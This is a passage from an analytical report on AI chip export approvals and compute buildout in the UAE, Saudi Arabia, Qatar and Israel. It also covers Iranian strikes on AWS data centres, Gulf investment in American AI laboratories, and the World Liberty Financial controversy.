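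A compromise would put only the most sensitive parts of G42 under American control, with a separate board. How much control Abu Dhabi gave up would depend on which parts those were. If they included the clusters, Abu Dhabi would keep the company's name and profits, but others would decide what it could train.

Finally, G42 could stay Emirati and ask for renewal. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try this, and it looks like the best choice if BIS agrees. BIS has 30 days to decide and another five to notify the applicant, so G42 should apply by 2 March 2027 to avoid a gap. But Washington could ask for something in return for each renewal, such as more of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest in the United States. It could also ask for a stake in G42, as the Trump administration did with Intel.

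Losing the exemption may matter less than its expiry date suggests. New deliveries under the exemption would stop, but the chips already installed would stay, and G42 could still apply for ordinary licences, as it did in 2025. The UAE also has some leverage, because Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own part of G42 and would lose money if G42 could no longer buy chips.

### The campus and its tenants

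Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster and the first phase of the 5-gigawatt campus. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The other 4 gigawatts are still only planned. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Builders have nearly finished the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, and an executive at a state AI company said work never stopped during the war, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. The Straits Times reports a cost of $30 billion for the full gigawatt, which is probably too low to include all the chips. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion for a data centre of this size, and The Wall Street Journal puts servers and infrastructure at $50 billion or more, according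 to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI замразява мегасделка за дата център в Абу Даби*.

OpenAI was supposed to be the main tenant, taking 1 gigawatt, which is about 20% of the whole campus and the size of Stargate UAE. But it had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to the Journal's report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. People familiar with the negotiations blamed the danger of attack. OpenAI says the infrastructure is making good progress. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government uses of AI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Those agreements make it a larger supplier of AI to the UAE, whether or not it rents the building.

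Nobody has published how many chips are installed or how many of them G42 can use as it likes. The reported plan of 2025 and the approval that followed are the best guides. A GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and needs roughly 2 kW with its share of cooling and other equipment. At 40% utilisation, the amounts would allow the following training runs:

| Hardware | GB300s | FLOP in 90 days | Days for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
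|---|---|---|---|
| G42's 2025 approval | 35,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 33 |
| G42's fifth of the reported yearly imports | 100,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 12 |
| American companies' four fifths | 400,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3 |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, if full | 100,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 12 |
| All of Stargate UAE, if full | 500,000 | 3.9 × 10^27 | 2 |

The chips approved for G42 in 2025 equal about 88,000 H100s, enough on their own to train a frontier-scale model if G42 put them all in one cluster and used them for nothing else. That is more than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for an entire country, but only about 5% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

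The 35,000 chips would fill only about a third of the first 200 megawatts. The July rule let G42 and the eight American companies buy the rest without a licence. The old one-fifth share no longer limits either side, so the share of compute that Emirati bodies can direct now depends on who buys the chips and who rents them. If OpenAI leases all of Stargate UAE, that share could be close to zero there, even though the cluster is in Abu Dhabi and an Emirati company leads the project.

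### What Emirati laboratories have trained

The UAE has been training its own language models for several years, mainly at two places. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models, which have nothing to do with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Both publish the weights. They have also published the sizes of several models and of the datasets, so the usual formula gives the compute:

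| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 180 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1,600 |

Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models when it came out. TII trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, rented from Amazon. K2-V2, the largest run in the table, used only a third more compute than Falcon 180B had two years earlier, while the world's AI computing capacity was more than tripling each year. It used about a twentieth of the compute of a frontier-scale model.

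MBZUAI and G42 developed K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, more cheaply by further training Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. G42 had removed Huawei's hardware the year before, but no American rule stopped it from using Chinese weights. A later version of K2 Think is built on MBZUAI's own K2-V2.

The state company ADNOC also has its own AI system, ENERGYai, which it developed with the Emirati company AIQ. The system uses a 70-billion-parameter language model and more than 50 years of company data, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November 2026 ADNOC nevertheless agreed to use a platform from the American laboratory OpenAI to coordinate its production and trading.

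G42's 35,000 GB300s could deliver K2-V2's training compute in less than two days. If Emirati models stay this far behind the frontier, a shortage of approved chips will no longer be a good explanation. More likely, G42 will have rented the chips to customers, or TII and MBZUAI will have lacked the people and data for a much larger run.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The UAE promoted itself to technology companies as a safe place with cheap energy. That became harder after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and in early March its drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage.

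AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*, and the damage in Bahrain later spread until that whole cloud region was offline.

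On 15 September AWS admitted that it can't restore data that customers kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It is still working on the other two zones. Most customers had already used backups to move to other regions. AWS has not said how much data the others lost. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* reports that the outages disrupted online shops, deliveries and payments around the Gulf, and that AWS had given customers $150 million in credits by the end of April.

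Core42 offers to keep data inside the country as a form of sovereignty, but this makes such a loss more likely, because a foreign backup is the best protection against a war at home. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that a state running its own data centres can't move its work abroad as easily as Amazon can. One solution is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that remains under the owner's law. Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases at a digital embassy in Luxembourg since 2019, but no Gulf state has one yet.

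A model is easier to protect than a country's databases because its weights fit on one disk. A developer can copy them abroad during training, so losing the originals would erase at most a few hours of work. The chips are more vulnerable because replacing them could take months, and after April 2027 G42 might need permission to do so.

In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of the site, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with better protection against air attack. The government would spread the other 4 gigawatts around the country and put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says only that work is progressing as planned and that it keeps the details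 under review.

The UAE could spread out the campus and still train frontier-scale models, because a single 200-megawatt site would be enough for a run. It could no longer use all 5 gigawatts for one run, but Emirati laboratories are nowhere near needing that. Each site will cost more because of the extra concrete, air defences and backup power, and American tenants may still prefer to be elsewhere.

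### Autonomy or hosting?

In Gulf News' *Pioneering AI*, Al Kaissi describes the UAE as moving from using AI to building it, powering it and supplying it to others. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues more cautiously that the Gulf gains autonomy gradually, by becoming a part of America's computing network that Washington would find hard to do without. Open models, cheap energy and a lot of capital would then give the Gulf increasing room to act independently.

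The other view is that the UAE provides land, power and money for an American industry. The chips and much of the software are American. The eight American companies can buy chips for the UAE with no end date, while the two Emirati ones can do so for nine months. Buying from another chipmaker would not help much, because AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals and no rival's chips yet match Nvidia's for training.

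The second view describes the present better. The largest share of Stargate UAE was always meant for American companies, whatever is running there in 2027, and the best models available to Emirati ministries come from OpenAI and Microsoft. Core42 is also enlarging a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. It needs no export licence for chips there, but the site is even more clearly subject to American law.

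Hosting can still lead to some autonomy if G42 buys a good part of the chips itself. A chip that G42 owns in Abu Dhabi will be useful for frontier training for about four years, even if BIS never approves another. Since the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, an Emirati company can also send a large closed model abroad without permission under that rule. With 35,000 GB300s of its own, the UAE could train a frontier-scale model that no American company owned, which very few countries outside the United States and China can do. To keep training such models into the 2030s, it would need new chips, and the US government decides whether it gets them.

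American politics could change the terms before then. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals, and they said before the November 2026 elections that they would investigate if they won control. Soliman doubts that Democrats would reverse the cooperation, because American cloud companies now depend on it too. He is probably right about the companies' own data centres, but G42's exemption is much easier to end because BIS only has to let it expire.

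## Chip licences for Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar also want to export computing power, but neither has the standing exemption from licensing that the UAE won. The US Commerce Department approves chips for each in fixed amounts. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, which the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud computing and develop AI models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. The state oil company Aramco bought 49% of the company on 1 November 2026 for about $2.6 billion in cash plus its own AI and computing assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. PIF keeps the other 51%.

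### The approval for 35,000 chips

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, the same amount it allowed G42. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approval is conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors compliance. The detailed conditions are secret. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that the wider agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE include terms against diversion to hostile states, and that Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

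*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) notes that Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covers only 6% of that total, though some of the chips are meant for data centres in the United States, where Humain needs no export licence.

The gap is just as wide in megawatts. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a project of up to 84 MW. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) gives the phases as about 6,000 B300s drawing 14 MW in late 2026, then about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips drawing 70 MW, which should follow from mid-2027. Of that 70 MW, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer. This works out at 2.3 kW per B300 and 3.3 kW per Rubin. At the B300 rate, the 35,000 approved chips would need about 82 MW. Humain is aiming for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more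 than 6 GW by 2034, so the approved chips would make up about 5% of the 2027 target and little more than 1% of the 2034 target.

Humain will probably need another approval for the 84 MW project itself, unless the American customer gets its own licence. Humain had already planned a first cluster of 18,000 GB300s. Adding 6,000 B300s leaves room under its existing approval for the equivalent of about 11,000 more, and the project's 21,000 Rubins would exceed that.

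### What Humain has built

Humain received its first Nvidia chips around the end of 2025, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. By September 2026 it was running a cloud service on Nvidia's B300s, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. It was also running a separate system with AMD's chips and Cisco's networking. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to expand that system to as much as 1 GW by 2030 (The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026)).

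Much more is under construction. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that a contract worth about $2.3 billion for a 250 MW data centre is being carried out, and that builders have been hired for the first phase of another site in Riyadh. At Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development, the Saudi firm DataVolt is building the first 100 MW of a campus with Humain. The Dutch cloud company Nebius has provisionally agreed to take up to half of that 100 MW from late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

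At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 1.7 GW target would cost about $65 billion, 25 times what Aramco is putting in. Humain therefore wants to sign up customers first and borrow against their contracts. In November the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for about 25 MW of chips and up to $373 million for substations and grid connections, which could eventually support 1 GW (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*). The power funding could support about 40 times as much capacity as the chip funding, and Saudi Arabia doesn't need US approval to build substations.

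The largest announced sites would mostly serve American companies. Amazon's AWS plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. According to *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI intend to build a data centre of more than 500 MW, which would help train xAI's Grok models. At 2.3 kW per chip, the data centre could hold over 200,000 chips. Together, the two projects would have about ten times as many chips as Humain's approval allows. The xAI project starts with the cluster of 18,000 GB300s, so an American laboratory may use about half of the chips approved for Humain.

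### The models

Humain's first models came from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency that had developed the ALLaM family for Arabic and English. *ALLaM* (2024) gives results for versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the largest scored 78% on questions from the Saudi examination authority, compared with 40% for Yi-1.5-Chat, a Chinese model half its size. Their scores on mathematics problems in Arabic were closer, at 57% and 50%, so training on Arabic text seems to have helped most with local knowledge.

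In August 2025 the company launched Humain Chat, a chatbot built on a new model, ALLaM 34B. Arabian Business' *هيومين السعودية تُطلق نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربي فائق القوة* reports that developers trained this one from scratch. More than 120 AI specialists worked on it, according to Ata's *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI*. If its training used 18 trillion tokens, like that of the Emirati Falcon model of the same size, it took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which 35,000 GB300s could deliver in about 30 hours. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, had three American models grade its answers to 23 prompts, each run five times, and judged it ready for practical use. The test is too small to rank ALLaM 34B against other models.

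Humain commissioned a larger model, humain-m3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, which further trained its own M3 model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. The model was announced in September 2026. HUMAIN (2026) reports that it had the highest average score on seven Arabic benchmarks among the frontier models tested. Training on a trillion tokens would take only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a day on 35,000 GB300s, even if all 428 billion parameters were used for every token. The actual figure is far lower because the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

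Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, also promised that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters would be available in Saudi Arabia on 15 December, and called the company "completely independent, resilient and sovereign" (Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). Amin did not name the model, but it is probably Chinese too, since Chinese laboratories released the largest open model in almost every month of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report cited in Global Times' *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*. Humain can run such a model without its developer's help, which gives it some independence, but it still needs American permission to get more chips.

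### Why the UAE has better terms

Humain has to apply again when it has used up its 35,000 chips, and Washington can revoke a licence for a single product or user. June Park told EnterpriseAM that such access "may be ephemeral". The big American companies are exempt in the UAE but need licences for their Saudi sites too. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes licensing as a laborious, often delayed process that can take months. BIS could also take away the UAE's status, but it would have to change a published regulation, and Microsoft and Oracle would have reason to object.

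Park offers several explanations for the difference. One is that the UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status that only India shares, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Major Non-NATO Allies. Compliance may matter too, because it is unclear whether Humain has anything comparable to BIS's export control officer in the UAE. The difference may also reflect timing, since the UAE agreed its framework with Washington in May 2025, six months before Saudi Arabia signed its own. The UAE then waited 14 months for its new status, and the same wait would give Saudi Arabia that status in January 2027.

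Chinese technology in Saudi Arabia is a less convincing reason. Huawei's cloud business has operated there since 2023. Fortune (2025) also mentions Saudi agreements with China on defence technology and reports that Aramco openly uses DeepSeek's models, which matters more now that Aramco owns almost half of Humain. But the UAE has Chinese ties too, and Park knows of no public statement that Washington prefers the UAE for this reason.

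The war with Iran, which BIS cited when it changed the UAE's status, probably explains most of it. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, and its officials then argued at the White House that India had received better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar's chip allowance is much larger than Saudi Arabia's, but Qatar did not get the UAE's status. The U.S. Department of Commerce "has agreed to authorize" exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November, which uses "SI" ("super intelligence") to mean AI. Up to 100,000 chips are for QAI, the national AI company owned by the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

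The security terms cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers' identities. BIS will monitor compliance. The November rule on rented compute also applies, so QAI would need another licence to let Chinese companies use more than about 200 GB300s.

The announcement sets no investment requirement for the chips. It only refers to a May 2025 economic partnership, worth at least $1.2 trillion, that includes direct investment in the United States. Qatar's commerce ministry mentions encouraging "reciprocal investments", and the Qatari state news agency gave no amounts, sites or timetable, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*. On paper, these terms are looser than the dollar-for-dollar investment reported for the Saudi and Emirati licences.

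The department doesn't name the type of chip, but it values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". That is at least $67,000 per chip, more than the roughly $56,000 per chip that an H200 server costs, which suggests recent models. If QAI's share consists of GB300s in one cluster, at 40% utilisation it could deliver:

100,000 × 2,500 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 90 days ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

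That is enough for nearly eight frontier-scale runs, or one every 12 days. Even 100,000 H100s could complete three. But QAI may not have all of its chips until the end of 2028, and the leading laboratories will have far more by then.

QAI is much more likely to rent out most of this compute. If its chips use as much power as Humain's, QAI's share would draw 230 to 330 MW. It would cost $2–3 billion a year to own and run, based on Epoch AI's estimate for large American cloud companies. Qatar itself can use very little of it. If all of the country's roughly three million people used 10,000 tokens a day from a model with 200 billion active parameters, about 560 GB300s running at 10% utilisation could serve them.

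QAI's other projects also look like those of an infrastructure investor. In October 2026 it was installing GPUs with the Qatari company MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Zawya's *Hamad Bin Khalifa University and Qai to advance AI research* describes its research partnership with the university, which concentrates on trust in AI. QAI also has a $20 billion venture with the investment company Brookfield for data centres in Qatar and abroad. EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026) reports that the partners will build one at the Drax power station in northern England, with up to 100 MW from early 2028. The chips there shouldn't count towards the 300,000, because the deal covers exports to Qatar.

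### The plan for Israel

A week after the Qatar deal, Nvidia announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Israeli buyers do not currently need a BIS licence for them, and JNS's *NVIDIA to deploy more than 200,000 GPUs across Israeli AI data centers* reports no direct government participation. The three countries compare as follows, assuming GB300s throughout:

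| | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Approval for Humain, 2025 | Deal through 2028 | Commercial orders through 2030 |
| Largest local company's share | 35,000 (Humain) | 100,000 (QAI) | About 100,000 (SDS AI) |
| FLOP that share could deliver in 90 days | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| Other operators | AWS, up to 150,000; xAI, over 500 MW | American companies, up to 200,000 | Crusoe, Nebius and Highrise AI, the rest |

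SDS AI is an Israeli company that builds its own data centres and leases computing power to customers such as Google and Microsoft. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* estimates that SDS AI will get half of the chips, and puts the whole plan at 450–500 MW and $25–30 billion. Industry sources quoted in CNA's *Nvidia says more than 200,000 GPUs to be deployed at AI sites* put the plan's cost at only several billion dollars. That is almost certainly too low, because the chips would cost $11 billion even at H200 server prices.

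Israel's bottleneck is electricity. Its regulator stopped issuing licences to data centre developers in July and has not resumed. The government has a target of 300,000 chips but no budget or timetable. So far, its national supercomputer programme offers researchers and companies 1,000 B200s at reduced prices, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026).

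Most of the planned capacity in the Gulf is for American companies. In Qatar, they account for two thirds of the planned chips. In Saudi Arabia, their share will be far larger than Humain's if AWS and xAI build what they have announced. In Israel, by contrast, Crusoe is the only American company among the four operators, though American customers may still rent much of the compute.

The US government can change the terms for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel. It can refuse Humain's next application or delay the authorisations it has promised Qatar. Israel does not currently need a licence, but BIS could impose a requirement, as it did for Brazil in November. The Diffusion Rule would have capped Israel at 49,900 H100s outside the approved operators, and 200,000 Blackwell or Rubin chips have at least nine times the computing power of that many H100s. Congress may also tighten the rules. Hancock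 reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has called for several chip-control bills to pass, and that the Republican chairman of the House committee on China wants export controls in the annual defence bill.

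## What Gulf investment in American AI companies buys

The Gulf states that depend on the US government for access to chips also own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The main investors are Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Saudi Arabia's Humain. They may hope to gain influence over a laboratory, compute and models at home, or easier export approvals. The steep rise in the value of the shares may also be reason enough to invest.

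### The shareholdings

QIA first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). Anthropic named MGX as a co-leader of its February 2026 round and QIA as a significant investor. Both invested again in May. Anthropic listed MGX among the significant investors, and QIA (2026) announced that it had also taken part. MGX also co-led OpenAI's March round, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026).

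| Company and date | Gulf investors | Size of round | Value of company | Share sold to all investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | QIA | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MGX, QIA | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | MGX | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | MGX, QIA | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

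The last column assumes that each valuation includes the new money. The Gulf funds' own shares are much smaller. EnterpriseAM reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, dated 26 October 2026, names no Gulf holder because none has the 5% stake that a company must disclose. To reach 5%, a fund would have needed about a quarter of all the shares Anthropic sold in the three rounds. Known backers also include vehicles linked to the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and to the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC.

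MGX and four other firms led only the venture investors' part of OpenAI's funding round, about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). That $10 billion bought about 1.2% of the company, and MGX got only some of that stake, though it may also hold shares it bought earlier.

Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, then exchanged its stake for SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. Humain calls itself a "significant minority shareholder", but it now holds a smaller share of a larger company. MGX has also invested in xAI.

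These have been very good investments on paper. Anthropic's existing investors expect it to list at a valuation of $1.5–1.75 trillion. At the lower figure, the shares that QIA bought in September 2025 would be worth roughly seven times what it paid, ignoring any shares Anthropic issued outside these rounds.

### Pledges and payments

The national pledges are far larger than these stakes. In 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, promised President Trump in person that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). QIA plans to invest $500 billion there over a decade, which Semafor notes is nearly as much as its current assets. The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) mentions estimates of $2 trillion in long-term Middle Eastern pledges to AI.

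Actual investment is much lower than the pledges. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) gives a reported total of up to $300 billion for Gulf investment in AI and puts the annual flow in the tens of billions. At that pace, investing $300 billion would take years, so the total probably includes commitments as well as money already invested. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar together hold a little over $5 trillion. The UAE's pledge alone equals more than a quarter of that, and it covers the whole American economy, not just AI.

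Some of the money is for data centres in the United States, including Stargate's. Core42, G42's cloud business, raised $550 million from HSBC in June 2026. It has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis and is expanding a site in New York. Together the two sites will have 80 MW, less than a tenth of the planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

### Why the laboratories take the money

In a leaked 2025 memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision to seek Gulf investment. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, but had moral reservations about enriching "dictators".

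Compute is the main reason laboratories need so much money. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes that report and puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. By the end of June 2026, however, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so Gulf money has mostly added to a reserve so far. The reserve is useful because a cloud company is more likely to build for a customer that can show it will be able to pay.

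Epoch AI takes the leak of Amodei's memo as a sign that the decision to seek Gulf investment was controversial inside Anthropic, though one leak can't show how many employees objected. The moral objection to the investment does not depend on how much influence the investors get, because the profits go to the ruling families' funds regardless.

Another objection is that a laboratory expecting to ask a government for billions more has a reason not to offend it, even if that government has no vote. This objection was more serious when Anthropic was small. With $132 billion in reserve and dozens of other investors, Anthropic could probably do without any single Gulf fund.

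### Influence over a laboratory

Anthropic's share structure gives outside investors little formal power. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the seven founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A fund with 5% of the ordinary shares would therefore have about 2.5% of the votes on those matters. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board, and would still do so if enough founders left for their special share to expire.

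Anthropic mentioned no board seat for MGX when it announced the February round. Microsoft, by comparison, got a board seat at G42 when it invested $1.5 billion in the company.

American law also gives Gulf funds a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can block or set conditions on foreign purchases that threaten national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. For companies with sensitive technology or data, it can also review smaller stakes if they come with a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. A fund that buys a few per cent without any of these rights usually avoids a review, but gives up the most useful forms of influence.

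### Compute and models at home

Humain's stake in xAI is the one most clearly linked to a project at home. Humain describes the $3 billion investment as building on the two companies' partnership for a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. If xAI builds the data centre, the kingdom will get a large cluster and Humain will get a major customer, but xAI will use the chips to train its own models.

OpenAI's case is less encouraging for investors. MGX co-led its funding round in March 2026, but the investment did not oblige OpenAI to become a tenant of Stargate UAE, and six months later it still hadn't signed a lease.

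Anthropic has no comparable project in the Gulf, although MGX and QIA have invested in it repeatedly. In a statement on the May round quoted by The National (2026), MGX welcomed more computing capacity for Claude but did not ask for any of it to be in Abu Dhabi. QIA's reasons were commercial too. A person familiar with its first investment told Semafor that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and for writing code.

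A Gulf government also doesn't need shares to use these models. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to any customer they serve. A copy of a model's weights would be worth much more to a country that wants independence, but none of the announced investments includes one.

Gulf investment may still affect where American companies build data centres. Epoch AI suggests that some of them plan to build in the Gulf partly to cultivate investors there. It cites Amelia Michael of the research organisation GovAI, who points out that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States and that the local workforce is small. If cheap power doesn't explain the Gulf's huge projects, access to capital may partly explain them. In that case, the investment brings data centres to the Gulf, though they mostly serve American users.

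### Matching investment and export approvals

Saudi Arabia and the UAE might count stakes in AI laboratories towards the dollar-for-dollar investment in American AI infrastructure that their licences reportedly require. A data centre for the 35,000 GB300s that Humain may buy would need 82 MW of power and, at $38 billion per gigawatt, cost about $3.1 billion. Humain's stake in xAI is almost exactly that size, though this may be a coincidence. Washington has kept the detailed conditions secret, so it isn't clear whether shares in a laboratory count as infrastructure or whether the investor must pay before the chips arrive.

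Neither the UAE's July 2026 exemption nor the Qatar announcement sets such a ratio. But BIS cited Emirati investment as one reason for the exemption, so investment in general helped, at least officially.

It is harder to show that a particular investment produced a particular approval. Hancock reports that the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum. Qatar got its deal six months after QIA's third investment in Anthropic. But Gulf funds have invested so often since 2025 that any approval would have followed some investment. The UAE also did far more than invest before July 2026, including fighting alongside the United States against Iran.

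### The World Liberty Financial stake

Members of Congress have focused on Aryam Investment 1's $500 million purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Aryam, which Sheikh Tahnoon backs, signed the deal on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, using company documents. ABC News' *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* reports that World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, then acknowledged it.

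Citing press reports, five senior Democrats wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that $218 million went up front to entities tied to the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) puts the Trump family's share at about $187 million. Two of Tahnoon's lieutenants who signed the deal hold top positions at G42, and another G42 executive advises World Liberty, according to Fortune (2026).

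Tahnoon and other investors have since also taken 49% of the company that World Liberty created to obtain a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). MGX separately used World Liberty's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Democrats allege that the payments influenced decisions about chips. House Oversight Democrats argue that the administration agreed to sell chips directly to G42 only after Tahnoon's deals with Trump. In an August 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the administration had reportedly overruled career staff when it upgraded the UAE's export status. She also noted that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. In an earlier report,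 Warren counted at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investments, according to the committee.

Wachsman calls the alleged link to chip policy "100% false" and denies that Trump or Witkoff had any part in the transaction (International Business Times, *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions*, 2026). The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there is no conflict of interest. In November Trump told 60 Minutes that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty, according to Meyer's *Democrats are preparing to probe the Trump family's finances*. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who leads BIS, testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the family, but he did not answer on behalf of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

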